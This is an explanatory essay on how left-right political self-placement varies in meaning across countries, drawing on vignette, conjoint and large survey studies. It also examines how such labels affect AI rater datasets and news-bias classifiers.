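Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people or parties. They reveal shifts along the scale, as when one person reserves the lowest numbers for revolutionaries and another gives them to anyone who wants higher taxes. The method has three steps:

1. Every respondent reads the same description, for example of a man who wants higher taxes on the rich and more public housing.
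2. Respondents place both him and themselves on the same scale.
3. The researcher compares each respondent's own position with the position that the same respondent gave to the invented man.

Suppose Jan and Petra both place themselves at 4 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), but Jan puts the invented leftist at 2 and Petra puts him at 5. Jan therefore sees himself as further right than the leftist, while Petra sees herself as further left. If both understood the description of the leftist in the same way, Petra is further left than Jan, even though they gave themselves the same score.

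The most cautious correction keeps only this order. It gives a 1 to people who place themselves to the left of the invented man, a 2 to people who place themselves level with him, and a 3 to people who place themselves to his right. Petra gets a 1 and Jan a 3. A second vignette allows a finer comparison. If Jan puts an invented rightist at 8 and Petra puts her at 9, one can express their own positions relative to the two invented people:

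corrected position = (self − leftist) / (rightist − leftist)

Jan's corrected position is (4 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.33, a third of the way from the leftist to the rightist. Petra's is (4 − 5) / (9 − 5) = −0.25, which puts her to the left of the leftist. Unlike the cautious version, this one assumes that each person's points are evenly spaced.

Both versions also assume that respondents judge themselves by the standard they apply to the invented people, and that they all understand the descriptions in the same way. Petra might break the first assumption by calling a stranger with her opinions left-wing but thinking of herself as normal. When respondents come from different countries, the second assumption is the harder one to meet.

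### What vignettes have found in Europe

Country specialists use the economic scale in much the same way across Europe. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asked them to place three invented parties on an 11-point economic scale. *Anchoring the Experts* (2014) found limited differences between countries, though Greece and Latvia seemed somewhat less comparable than the rest.

Ordinary voters did only slightly worse in the nine-country survey by Lin and Lee, which had about 2,000 respondents per country. Their three invented parties differed on regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity. The left-wing party was the furthest left on all four, the right-wing party was the furthest right on all four, and the third was in between. Lin and Lee then calculated how much of the variation in the placements was due to country:

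country share = (C + CV) / (V + C + CV)

V is the variation between the three parties. C is the variation between countries that shifts all the parties together, and CV is the variation between countries that affects one party differently from the others. If everyone in Europe used the scale in the same way, the share would be 0.

The result was 0.112. Lin and Lee got about 0.9 when they did the same calculation for an older study of political efficacy (the feeling of having a say in government), which had concluded that answers from China and Mexico were not comparable. By this standard the left-right scale works well. But the share leaves out disagreement between people in the same country, so 0.112 does not mean that country explains 11% of all differences. Making the invented left-wing and right-wing parties more extreme would also increase V and make the share smaller.

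Lin and Lee compared the countries in pairs and found that Hungary and Poland stood out. They suggest this may be because left-wing and right-wing parties in post-communist party systems often combine economic and social positions in unusual ways. If so, the problem goes beyond how people use the numbers on the scale, because someone used to parties that favour only redistribution or only cultural diversity might not know where to place the invented left-wing party, which favoured both.

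Vignettes about culture raised much larger doubts about comparing countries. *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics and co-authors* (2025), a notice from the Hungarian research group RECENS, describes *Who's left, who's right?*, an April 2025 article by Dömötör Gere, Dávid Kollár and Stefkovics. They interviewed 30,000 people by telephone in 30 European countries and asked them to place two invented people, one leftist and one rightist, on a left-right scale. Countries differed significantly in the order in which respondents placed the two, in the average placements and in the distance between them. The three researchers advise others to correct for these differences or at least acknowledge them.

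A statistically significant difference can be small. With around 1,000 people per country, and answers that typically spread about 2.5 points around the average, a gap of roughly 0.2 points between two countries is already significant. Differences in order matter more than differences in averages, since averages can differ just because people use the numbers differently. If many people in a country place the supposed leftist to the right of the supposed rightist, they associate those cultural opinions with the other side, as might a Slovak who knows the left as the more traditional camp.

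The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because they covered different policies and countries. Three of the four policies in Lin and Lee's descriptions were economic, and most of their countries were in Western Europe. Gere and his co-authors covered far more countries and asked only about culture, where the meaning of "left" varies more. Comparisons between countries such as France and Sweden therefore seem fairly safe if the question specifies economic policies, but comparisons across the whole of Europe or on cultural questions seem riskier.

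Weber (2011), in *Testing for measurement equivalence of individuals' left-right orientation*, used a statistical test without vignettes. The study found that differences in how people used the left-right scale did not prevent comparisons of country averages, but that the relation between self-placement and other opinions might not be comparable for East Germany, Finland and France.

The number of points on the scale can also matter. A 10-point scale has no exact middle, unlike an 11-point scale, so people without an opinion might skip the question more often. *10 points versus 11 points* (2016) reports an experiment in six countries that gave each version to half of the respondents. People who like the middle seemed to find a "virtual centre" on the 10-point scale, but the results were inconsistent between countries. A vignette would not show which of these people had no opinion.

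### Conjoint experiments and the Japanese labels

Vignettes usually present a whole package of policies, so they cannot show which policy made an invented party look left-wing. Scholars also disagree about whether voters have policy in mind. According to *How Voters Form Left-Right Images of Parties*, many researchers assume that voters use "left" and "right" to summarise policy differences, while an equally large literature doubts that most voters can connect policies with the two sides.

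A conjoint experiment, also called a choice experiment, tests this by varying several policies at once. Respondents might see two invented Japanese politicians and say which of them is more conservative (*hoshu*):

| Issue | Politician A | Politician B |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Revise it | Keep it |
| Consumption tax | Lower it | Raise it |
| Same-sex marriage | Allow it | Do not allow it |
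| Nuclear power | Phase it out | Expand it |

A computer draws each position at random, and respondents judge several such pairs. Politicians who want to revise the constitution are therefore no more likely than others to want a higher tax, so the researcher can look at the pairs that disagree about the constitution and count how often people choose the politician who would revise it. Suppose they do so 80% of the time, but in pairs that disagree about the tax, they choose the politician who would raise it only 54% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so in this example people's understanding of *hoshu* depends heavily on the constitution and very little on tax.

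Amira's experiment on Trump also used an invented politician, but varied only his attitude to Trump. A conjoint experiment can compare the influence of many features. It also avoids the main weakness of the German open answers, because respondents do not choose which positions they see.

Hirofumi Miwa, Reiko Arami and Masaki Taniguchi brought this method to Japan in *Detecting Voter Understanding of Ideological Labels Using a Conjoint Experiment*. Japan suits the method because several pairs of labels are in use there. Researchers can show the same politicians to different groups and ask one group who is more *hoshu* ("conservative") and another who is further right. If both groups base their answers on the same policies, the labels are interchangeable in practice. If they don't, a dataset that treats the labels as translations of each other contains an error.

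The design can also distinguish between two explanations for why many younger Japanese voters call the Communist Party conservative. If they have a different idea of what *hoshu* means, their choices should depend on different policies than older voters' choices do. If they share their elders' idea but have a different impression of the Communists, old and young should choose alike when no party names appear.

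Conjoint experiments cover only the policies the researcher lists, and random combinations can produce implausible politicians. They may also make people seem to have thought more about policy than they have, because the table shows them little besides policies. Averages can also hide disagreement. A figure of 80% could mean that everybody follows the constitutional issue four times out of five, or that 60% of people always follow it and the other 40% guess. Asking each person to make several choices helps to tell these apart, because people who guess will not choose consistently.

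## How well self-placement matches policy attitudes across countries

Anyone with a file of raters' self-placements needs to know how well those answers predict opinions on actual policies. The broadest evidence comes from the September 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues. They combined 1,299 questions from nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies, with 47.5 million answers from 1.14 million people in 141 countries. They then placed people on four scales:

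- **Social liberalism**, which includes views on immigration.
- **Economic left-right.**
- **Democratic commitment**, a mixture of authoritarian values and satisfaction with how democracy works.
- **Anti-elite sentiment**, a mixture of perceived corruption and distrust of institutions.

### Putting different surveys on one scale

The Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey ask different questions, so researchers cannot directly compare a Kenyan's answers in one with a Norwegian's in the other. Ibrahim and colleagues first matched questions that ask about the same thing and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. This is difficult because related questions, such as "Immigrants take jobs away" and "immigrants are good for the economy", can share few words and run in opposite directions. If a researcher codes one of them backwards, the numbers still look plausible. Correcting the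 direction of 277 questions changed the results more than any choice of statistical model did. The team used Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, for some of this work after checking that it agreed with human coders on 52 of 56 test questions.

The next step was to estimate how the answer to each question depends on a person's position. For a question with two possible answers, the model they used (a graded response model) comes down to this:

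P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (position − b)))

Here b is the position at which half of people agree, and a is how sharply the question separates people on either side of that point. Suppose agreeing is the conservative answer and b is 1. Someone at 0, the world median, has a 27% chance of agreeing if a is 1 and a 12% chance if a is 2. For someone at 2, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. Questions with more than two answer options have a separate b for each step between options.

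Shared questions let the model compare people who took different surveys. If one survey asks about abortion and gay marriage, and another asks about gay marriage and divorce, the answers on gay marriage show how the two groups of people compare. The model can then relate the abortion and divorce questions, although nobody answered both. Only 134 of the 1,299 questions appear in more than one programme, but every pair of programmes shares at least one. Once a and b are fixed for each question, a person or language model that answers the same questions later can also be given a position.

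All of this assumes that a and b are the same in every country, which is measurement invariance under another name.

### From a correlation to a guess about two people

Ibrahim and colleagues excluded left-right self-placement from all four scales so they could use it as a separate check. They had self-placements from 186,348 people in 83 countries. Within countries, people who placed themselves further right tended to be more socially conservative, but the correlation was only +0.17, and it was zero or negative in 21 countries.

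It is hard to judge from a correlation how useful a label would be in practice. One way is to draw two people at random from the same country and guess that the one further right by label is also the more socially conservative. If the two variables are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them), the chance of being right is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. The formula has a simple geometric reading. One can draw the two variables as arrows at an angle whose cosine is r, and the chance of a wrong guess is that angle divided by 180 degrees. Unrelated variables are at right angles, which gives a wrong guess half the time. A correlation of +0.50, as in France, corresponds to 60 degrees, so the guess is wrong one time in three.

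| Country | Correlation of right-wing self-placement with social conservatism | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.51 | 67% |
| France | +0.50 | 67% |
| Austria | +0.48 | 66% |
| Overall, within countries | +0.17 | 55% |
| Bulgaria | −0.13 | 46% |
| Latvia | −0.15 | 45% |
| Czechia | −0.18 | 44% |
| Slovakia | −0.20 | 44% |

Even in the United States, guessing from the label would be wrong for about one pair of people in three. In Slovakia, guessing the opposite of what the label suggests would be right slightly more often. These figures are approximate because people pick whole numbers, cluster near the middle of the scale and often choose the same number.

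Random pairs include many people who are close together on the scale, but most analysts care more about the difference between a clear leftist and a clear rightist. If two people are two standard deviations apart on the label (roughly a 3 and an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10), the chance of a correct guess rises to 80% where the correlation is +0.51 and 60% where it is +0.17. It falls to 39% where the correlation is −0.20. Choosing raters from the two ends of the scale therefore makes guesses more accurate where the label already works, but less accurate where its meaning is reversed.

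The true correlations are probably somewhat stronger than these figures. Self-placement is measured with a single question, and the social scale also contains measurement error. Both pull the correlations towards zero. Correcting for the error in the social scale alone would raise +0.51 to about +0.59 and +0.17 to about +0.20, so that error does not explain why self-placement matches social attitudes so much better in America than elsewhere.

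Using an American survey, *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) found that self-placement accounts for more than 61% of the variation in people's average agreement with policy positions, which implies a correlation of about 0.78. These are good conditions for a close match, because the average covers several policy areas and the survey concerns one country's own disputes. Even so, right-leaning people agreed with more liberal policies than their self-placement would suggest.

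### Economic views and the other two scales

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who placed themselves further right tended to hold more right-wing economic views in 46 of the 53 countries where this could be tested, but the overall correlation was only +0.13. It was +0.47 in the United States and +0.41 in Canada, and about zero in Taiwan, Indonesia, Nigeria and Tunisia. Self-placement had an overall correlation of +0.05 with democratic commitment and −0.06 with anti-elite sentiment.

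Those last two near-zero figures matter because people in many countries disagree mainly about democracy or elites. Iraq ranks low among countries for disagreement on social and economic questions (14th and 15th percentiles) but high for disagreement about democracy (79th) and elites (93rd), so a left-right survey would wrongly suggest consensus. Of the 81 countries with data on all four scales, 39 were most divided over democracy or elites. If raters in those countries disagree about an answer on corruption or strong leaders, a left-right label will do little to explain why.

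Keskintürk (2025), in *Left-Right Identities and Political Preferences*, got a similar result with a much simpler method. He took seven economic and seven cultural questions from a joint round of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey and correlated each with self-placement in 78 countries. In most countries the relation was very weak, and the exceptions were a few rich Western democracies. Some correlations ran opposite to the direction he expected, reaching −0.4. His summary score ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, so a country with a strongly reversed label would count as well aligned. Because this scoring can only overstate how well self-placement matches attitudes, the weak results are more convincing. But the study isn't an independent replication, because the larger dataset includes part of the same World Values Survey round.

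Age, education or income would be a poor replacement for the label. The largest typical gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found between two demographic groups was 0.29 standard deviations, between people over 65 and people under 30 on social liberalism. The views of these two groups still overlap by about six sevenths. Country is not enough either, since 76% of the variation in social views and 88% in economic views is between people in the same country.

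### Bundling: the United States and Austria as opposites

A label that predicts social views well can predict economic views only to the extent that the two go together or people use the label for both. By the same formula, the American bundling figure of +0.70 means that the more socially conservative of two random people is also the more economically right-wing 75% of the time. In Austria, where the figure is −0.47, this happens 34% of the time.

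After the United States, bundling is strongest in Canada (+0.46) and Germany, followed by Finland and Switzerland (both +0.35). Only 19 of the 83 countries exceed +0.1, and 14 are below −0.1. Almost all of the 19 are wealthy, long-established democracies, where political scientists have done most of their research on whether people's opinions correlate with one another.

Austria is such an outlier that Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a mistake. The figure comes from 10,329 people, who typically answered twelve social and ten economic questions. They checked every question and found none scored in the wrong direction. They think the result fits what is known about the European radical right, whose voters are often socially conservative and economically on the left. Self-placement still predicts social views almost as well in Austria as in France. If Austrians chose their labels purely on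 social grounds, those further right would tend slightly towards the economic left (0.48 × −0.47 is about −0.23). An analyst who reads "right" as "against redistribution" could therefore be wrong about Austrians, even though the label is a good guide to their views on gay rights and immigration.

Bundling also depends on how closely people follow politics. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people don't organise their opinions along one line, and that the people who do are those who follow politics. In the United States, the correlation rises from +0.15 among the least interested third to +0.30 in the middle third and +0.54 among the most interested. All three are below the national figure of +0.70, presumably because only some of the American surveys asked about political interest. Ten other countries show a similar rise. In the remaining 63 countries with data,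 the correlation is near zero at every level of interest, so choosing politically interested raters there would not make "left" or "right" a better summary of their views.

It is unclear why some publics bundle their opinions and others do not. Keskintürk argues that people have more structured beliefs where parties are organised along clear ideological lines. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related idea, that bundling is stronger where parties are further apart, and found almost no relation across 80 countries (a correlation of +0.09). Hungary and Bangladesh have party systems as polarised as Switzerland's, but their publics lean slightly towards the opposite combination of opinions. The two results are compatible, because parties can be far apart without offering voters the same package of policies from one election to the next, and because a test of 80 countries could have missed any correlation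 weaker than about 0.31.

### An earlier test in 99 nations

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019) had already asked whether cultural and economic conservatism go together, using 229 national samples from 99 nations in the World Values Survey. The samples date from 1989 to 2014 and include 325,802 people. They paired each of three cultural measures (sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with each of two economic ones (social welfare and private ownership of business) and calculated the six correlations in each nation, rather than trying to build a common scale.

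The average correlation between cultural and economic conservatism was small and negative for every pair of measures. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7% to 21% of nations and significantly negative in 34% to 58%. So people who are conservative about culture are, if anything, more often on the economic left.

Their explanation is that many people want either protection or freedom in both culture and the economy. Someone who values security and certainty may like both traditional norms and a generous welfare state because they make life more predictable. Consistent with this, people with a strong need for security were more conservative on culture but further left on the economy, while those with more education and income tended to be the reverse. Political debate can override this tendency by teaching people that cultural and economic conservatism belong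 together. That would explain why the two had a slight positive correlation mainly among politically engaged people in developed and less traditional countries.

The negative pattern is weaker in the newer data, where 54% of countries have a negative correlation, no more than one would expect by chance. The two results are closer than they seem because, with about 3,300 people per nation on average, even a correlation of −0.035 is statistically significant. The choice of questions also matters, since the most negative pair was immigration and business ownership, whereas the newer social scale averages over many issues. Neither dataset supports the American assumption that social conservatives probably favour free markets.

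### Why "left" is reversed in some post-communist countries

The four countries with negative values in the table (Slovakia, Czechia, Latvia and Bulgaria) were all under communist rule until about 1990. Besides the association of "left" with the old regime, Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on what left-wing governments did afterwards. In *When Left Is Right*, Tavits and Letki (2009) examined government spending in 13 post-communist democracies from 1989 to 2004. They found that left-wing parties spent less than right-wing parties in total, on health and on education, the opposite of what the usual theory predicts. They argue that this happened because these countries were building a democracy and a market economy at the same time. Left-wing parties had stronger incentives and better opportunities to tighten budgets, while right-wing parties had to spend more to relieve economic hardship.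 They use Hungary and Poland as examples.

*When left or right do not matter* disputes the result because Tavits and Letki measured each government's ideology from party manifestos, which made governments from the mid-1990s onwards look more left-wing than they were. With that bias corrected, ideology had no effect on spending. In both analyses, the Western expectation that left-wing governments spend more did not hold, so a voter who wanted higher spending could not rely on the word "left" to find it.

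Government spending is only indirect evidence of Slovak voters' social views. *Conservation Motivation, Social Equality and Left-Right Ideological Preferences* (Hadarics, 2017) offers a closer comparison, using the 2012 European Social Survey. Its Western sample covers Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and its Eastern sample covers Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, with nearly 8,000 people in each sample. The correlations below are calculated from the paper's published variances and covariances.

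| People further right on the scale were more or less likely to agree that ... | Western sample | Eastern sample |
|---|---|---|
| Government should reduce income differences | −0.26 | −0.16 |
| Gay people should be free to live as they wish | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Immigrants make the country a better place | −0.16 | +0.08 |

Right-wing self-placement is related to attitudes on income in the same direction in both samples, but the samples differ on social issues. In the East, self-placement is unrelated to attitudes on gay rights, and its relationship with attitudes on immigration is weakly reversed. This agrees with Lindqvist's finding that Czechs who were more tolerant of homosexuality placed themselves slightly further right. The survey was conducted before large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015, so the immigration result may have changed since.

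Hadarics traces the difference to people who value tradition and rules. In both regions they were less favourable to minorities and immigrants. In the East they were also more in favour of income equality, which decades of communist rule had made the conventional view. This support drew many of them to the left.

Vachudova and Hooghe (2009) describe the same combination among parties. They associate communism with far-left economic positions and strongly traditional, authoritarian and nationalist positions on other questions. They argue that pressure from the European Union during accession led some parties to move away from it, though at different times in different countries.

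Personal experience probably sustains the association. *Communist Legacies and Left-Authoritarianism* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2019) used 157 surveys from 88 countries, 24 of them post-communist. It counted people as left-authoritarian if they placed themselves on the left and were less supportive of democracy. Left-authoritarians were more common in post-communist countries than elsewhere, and people who had lived under communism for longer were more likely to be left-authoritarian. Attending religious services, especially Catholic ones, weakened this effect. Opposition to democracy and opposition to gay marriage are different attitudes, but both fit the idea that older citizens learned "left" as the name of the order they grew up in. If so, the reversed meaning should fade as those generations die.

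The shared history does not produce the same label everywhere, however. Aspelund (2013), in *Conservative values have a different effect on political orientation*, compared how resistance to change related to self-placement in 13 formerly communist countries, using surveys from 2006 and 2008:

| Relation of resistance to change with self-placement | Countries |
|---|---|
| With the right, as in Western Europe | Croatia, Slovenia |
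| With the left | Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Slovakia |
| None | Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Russia |
| Different in the two years | Poland, Romania, Ukraine |

Bulgaria, Czechia and Slovakia are the safest examples of reversal because it appears both here and in the newer data. The changes in Poland, Romania and Ukraine within two years could be real, but a weak correlation can also gain or lose statistical significance by chance. The table supports Aspelund's warning against treating the region as one group. A rule that flips "left" and "right" for every former communist country would introduce new errors for Croats and Slovenes.

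### Thin economic data and uneven social questions

The economic scale is the weakest part of Ibrahim and colleagues' dataset. Many countries have only one question about redistribution, and the Afrobarometer has no question on economic left and right, so bundling is unknown for most of Africa. Five questions, all from one survey module on the role of government, connect the economic items in the national election studies to those in the international programmes. Two ways of calculating country averages gave results that correlated at only 0.70 on this scale, compared with 0.96 or more on the other three. The strong correlations for the United States and Austria are reliable enough, but for a country with few economic questions, a correlation near zero may partly reflect poor measurement.

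The social scale has more data, but its questions work less consistently across regions. How sharply each question separates people has a correlation of 0.28 between regions, compared with 0.57 for the economic scale and 0.91 for anti-elite sentiment. In the Middle East and North Africa, this measure for the social questions had essentially no correlation with its values for the world as a whole (−0.05). Different surveys also give different results for the same public. Icelanders in the national election study came out 0.78 standard deviations more conservative than Icelanders in the European Social Survey, a gap nearly three times as large as the typical one between old and young.

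These problems distort rankings of countries more than correlations within a country, where people answer the same questions in the same setting. But they affect the correlations too. Self-placement correlated with social views at +0.27 in the International Social Survey Programme and at +0.13 in the World Values Survey. Part of the difference comes from the countries each survey covers, and part may come from the questions. If two countries' correlations differ by 0.05, the mix of surveys could easily be the reason.

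Most of the surveys are from 2021 or later, and the dataset has only one snapshot of each country, so it cannot show change over time. For example, it does not show whether +0.51 in the United States is higher or lower than before Trump's first campaign, or whether the reversal in Slovakia is already fading among people who grew up after communism.

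## Political-leaning labels in training data and news ratings

Political self-placement predicts Americans' opinions better than it predicts most other people's, so political labels need particular care in datasets that combine countries. In one well-documented dataset, collected by Ali and colleagues, 1,095 American and German raters each scored five chatbot answers for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, sensitivity and emotional awareness.

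### One political scale for Americans and Germans

Asked to choose one of five political positions, 587 raters chose "liberal" or "rather liberal", 300 chose "centre", and 208 chose "rather conservative" or "conservative". The Germans took the survey in German. The paper's appendix includes the German definitions of toxicity and the other qualities, but not the German words for the five positions. If the Germans saw the word *liberal*, they could have read it as either tolerant or free-market, its two German senses. If they saw *links* ("left") or *progressiv*, their question was clearer but different from the one the Americans answered.

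The raters' party preferences reduce this uncertainty. Only 28 raters supported the FDP, so even if all of them called themselves liberal, they would make up less than 5% of the 587 raters on the liberal side of the scale. The Greens had 135 supporters, the Social Democrats 66 and the Left Party 65. Supporters of these parties who call themselves liberal probably mean that they are tolerant. The prompts all concerned gender, and on that subject this German sense of "liberal" matches the American one. The label has therefore probably done little harm in this dataset, but the same form would be riskier if people were rating answers about taxes.

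"Conservative" may be a bigger problem, because most of the conservatives in the pool were probably American. The pool included 193 supporters of the Republicans, but only 56 of the Christian Democrats and 28 of the AfD. American politics also influenced the answers that people rated. To vary the answers, Ali and colleagues told a language model to write some of them as a Republican voter would, and German raters read them all in translation.

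### Why a country term is not enough

Ali and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of politics, country, gender, age and ethnicity. In simplified form, it looks like this:

tendency to agree = c × German + p × conservative + other terms

Here "German" is 1 for raters in Germany and 0 for raters in the United States, and "conservative" is 1 for conservatives and 0 for liberals. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware. If a liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing, an otherwise similar conservative would have a 56% chance. The equation has only one coefficient for "conservative", p, so the estimated effect is the same in both countries. With an interaction term, d × German × conservative, the effect would be p in the United States and p + d in Germany.

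The country term was not statistically significant for any of the five qualities. But two countries can have the same average even when the label has opposite effects in them, as in the wealth-tax example.

An example with invented figures shows how far the single p can be from the truth. Suppose 600 American and 400 German raters score answers on a five-point scale, and each group is half liberal and half conservative. American conservatives give scores 0.4 points higher than American liberals do, while German conservatives give scores 0.1 points lower than German liberals do. The regression without an interaction term averages the two gaps:

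(600 × 0.4 + 400 × (−0.1)) / 1,000 = 0.2

The pooled gap of 0.2 is half the American gap and has the wrong sign for Germany, yet it would look statistically significant. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about one point, the standard error of the pooled gap is about 0.06, so the gap is more than three standard errors from zero. For the Germans alone, the gap of −0.1 has a standard error of 0.1, so the data show no clear difference between German liberals and conservatives.

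In a simple regression of this kind, a country's weight also depends on its balance of liberals and conservatives. The weight is n × s × (1 − s), where n is the country's number of raters and s is the share who are conservative. If only 10% of the Germans were conservative, their weight would fall from 100 to 36 while the American weight stayed at 150, and the pooled gap would rise to 0.3. So if a company recruits too few conservatives in one country, its estimate will mostly describe the other.

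A mixed label can also affect how a trained model behaves. Ali and colleagues tuned seven open models on liberals' ratings and, separately, on the same number of conservatives' ratings. The models tuned on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers do not report balancing either group by country, so part of this difference could come from differences between German and American raters.

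The raters' agreement scores show no sign of a serious clash of standards within the groups. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. If liberals in the two countries had judged toxicity very differently, one might expect them to agree less than women did. But toxicity is only one quality, and the political groups differed mainly on the others.

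Estimating a separate effect for each country becomes harder as the number of countries grows. The research behind the Community Alignment dataset covered 15,000 people in five countries, which is enough for separate estimates if the groups are of similar size. PRISM, another collection of preference labels, has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Its average of 20 people per country is far too few to estimate what "conservative" predicts in each.

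### News ratings and the American centre

Researchers who label texts rather than people often start from ratings of news outlets. Ad Fontes Media defines its left-right axis by the positions of elected officials in the United States, and AllSides bases its ratings on the views of Americans. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) judges an outlet's politics in 16 policy areas. Most of these, such as taxes and immigration, are disputed in many countries, but gun rights and voter identification are much more partisan issues in the United States than in Germany, where adults must hold an identity document anyway.

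These choices are reasonable for American readers, who want to know how an outlet compares with the politics around them. AllSides rates outlets carefully, combining blind surveys, reviews by editors and feedback from the public, but its ratings are still relative to the American centre. A British newspaper can support the Conservatives and still take a tax-funded health service for granted, a position that would be on the left in the United States.

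The ratings reach language technology mainly through classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new texts. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) collected 12 datasets for sorting texts into left, centre and right. All 12 are in English and concern American politics, and seven take their labels from AllSides. They note that "left" in these data mostly means liberal ideology and the views of the Democratic Party, while "right" means conservative and Republican views. A classifier trained on these data could easily mislabel an English translation of an FDP manifesto, because the party calls itself liberal, which would suggest the left, but has a tax policy that would suggest the right.

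Most of the AllSides datasets give every article the rating of the outlet that published it. Volf and Simko accept this because earlier research found that individual articles' labels differed from the outlet's rating in only 3.11% of cases. This suggests that outlet ratings are a reasonable substitute for article labels, but both use the American scale. If an outlet's rating is too far left by the standards of its own country, article labels on the same scale will be too.

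Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, turned MBFC's 16 policy areas into questions for GPT-3.5. They asked whether each outlet leaned left or right in each area, and gave the model a definition of both sides. They then trained a smaller model to predict MBFC's overall rating from the answers. It was right for 93.5% of the test outlets, compared with 88.1% for a version based on questions the researchers wrote themselves.

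A high score here means close agreement with MBFC, which Mujahid and colleagues describe as centred on the United States. The predictions were more accurate for American outlets than foreign ones, which the researchers attribute to the larger amount of American material in GPT-3.5's training data. Another possible reason is that some of the 16 areas are weak indicators of a foreign outlet's politics, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

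### When an outlet has no rating

Many outlets outside the English-speaking world have no American bias rating. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) examined which news sources Google shows to people in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. They collected 143,976 results from 4,296 outlets over three weeks in 2024. They used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) ratings to study political bias, but found none for most of the Brazilian outlets, so they left Brazil out of that part of the analysis.

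MBFC had ratings for 951 of the 3,082 British and American outlets. Hernandes and Corsi used GPT-4o to rate another 307, then checked a tenth of these by hand. Apart from sports outlets without a political bias, the checked ratings matched those of AllSides or Ad Fontes. Rated outlets accounted for 72% of the British and American search results.

The study's conclusion that Google's results lean slightly left therefore applies to two of its three countries. Leaving Brazil out was better than guessing, because readers can see the gap and allow for it. A language model could have supplied the Brazilian labels, but checking them against American ratings could not have shown whether they made sense in Brazil.

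British outlets do have ratings, so the problem with them is less obvious. Hernandes and Corsi put them on the same seven-point scale as American outlets, from far left to far right. If the British political centre is to the left of the American one, some outlets that are centrist in Britain will count as left. This could make the search results look further left than British readers would judge them to be, but the study has no British scale to measure the size of the effect.

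### "Liberal" on both sides of a European scheme

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) separates the two meanings of "liberal" by attaching the word to a policy. It uses eight policy issues from earlier research on voting advice applications in seven European countries. Support for a "liberal economic policy", meaning free markets, deregulation and privatisation, counts as right, while support for a "liberal society", meaning civil rights, gender equality and protection of minorities, counts as left.

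They used GPT-5.4-mini to decide whether documents in the training data of several language models supported or opposed each policy. The score for an issue is

score = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing ones. It runs from −1, if every document with a view is opposed, to +1, if every such document is in favour. The table gives the scores for The Pile, a large collection of mostly English texts, calculated from the published counts.

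| Policy | Support counts as | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Left | 1,061 | 313 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society | Left | 2,697 | 887 | +0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | Left | 971 | 447 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 792 | 559 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | Right | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
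| Liberal economic policy | Right | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Right | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 |

An American would call this collection liberal, while an FDP voter would call it socially liberal but opposed to economic liberalism, and could see both in the table. The scheme still combines the scores on the eight issues into "left" and "right", but anyone who disagrees with that step can use the separate scores. This also matters for chatbots, because the models' answers on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with their training data.

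Some issues are harder to recognise than others. Two people labelled a sample of 200 documents, and Ceron and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for liberal economic policy and 0.55 for liberal society. Even when "liberal society" is defined as equal rights, people can disagree about whether a particular article supports it.

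### Dutch readers and "progressive"

*DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019), a Dutch study, does not use the label "liberal". Newspaper subscribers read articles from Dutch papers and said which political direction, if any, each article favoured, choosing one or more of "left", "right", "progressive" and "conservative". "Progressive" made up 7.7% of the answers and "left" 5.7%, while "conservative" and "right" each made up about 2.8%. Yeh and colleagues suggest that "progressive" is the more relevant word in the Netherlands.

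The difference between how often Dutch readers ticked "left" and "progressive" is small, and almost three quarters of the answers were "not applicable" or "don't know". But it suggests that readers did not treat the two words as synonyms. If the only options had been "left" and "right", some readers would have had to pick a word they would not otherwise have chosen. Leaving out "liberal" probably helped, since supporters of the VVD and of D66 could both claim the word.

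Raters agreed poorly on how partisan an article was, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.18 even after the researchers had removed unreliable raters and articles. This may be partly because the researchers had added their questions to an existing reader survey and kept the instructions short.

The dataset also casts doubt on using an outlet's leaning as a label for its articles. Yeh and colleagues had no Dutch equivalent of AllSides, so they calculated each paper's leaning by averaging where its subscribers placed themselves on a scale from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right). The averages ran from −0.64 for *de Volkskrant* to +0.07 for the regional paper *de Stentor*. Papers whose readers were further from the centre had only a weak tendency to publish more partisan articles (a rank correlation of 0.21 across 11 papers).

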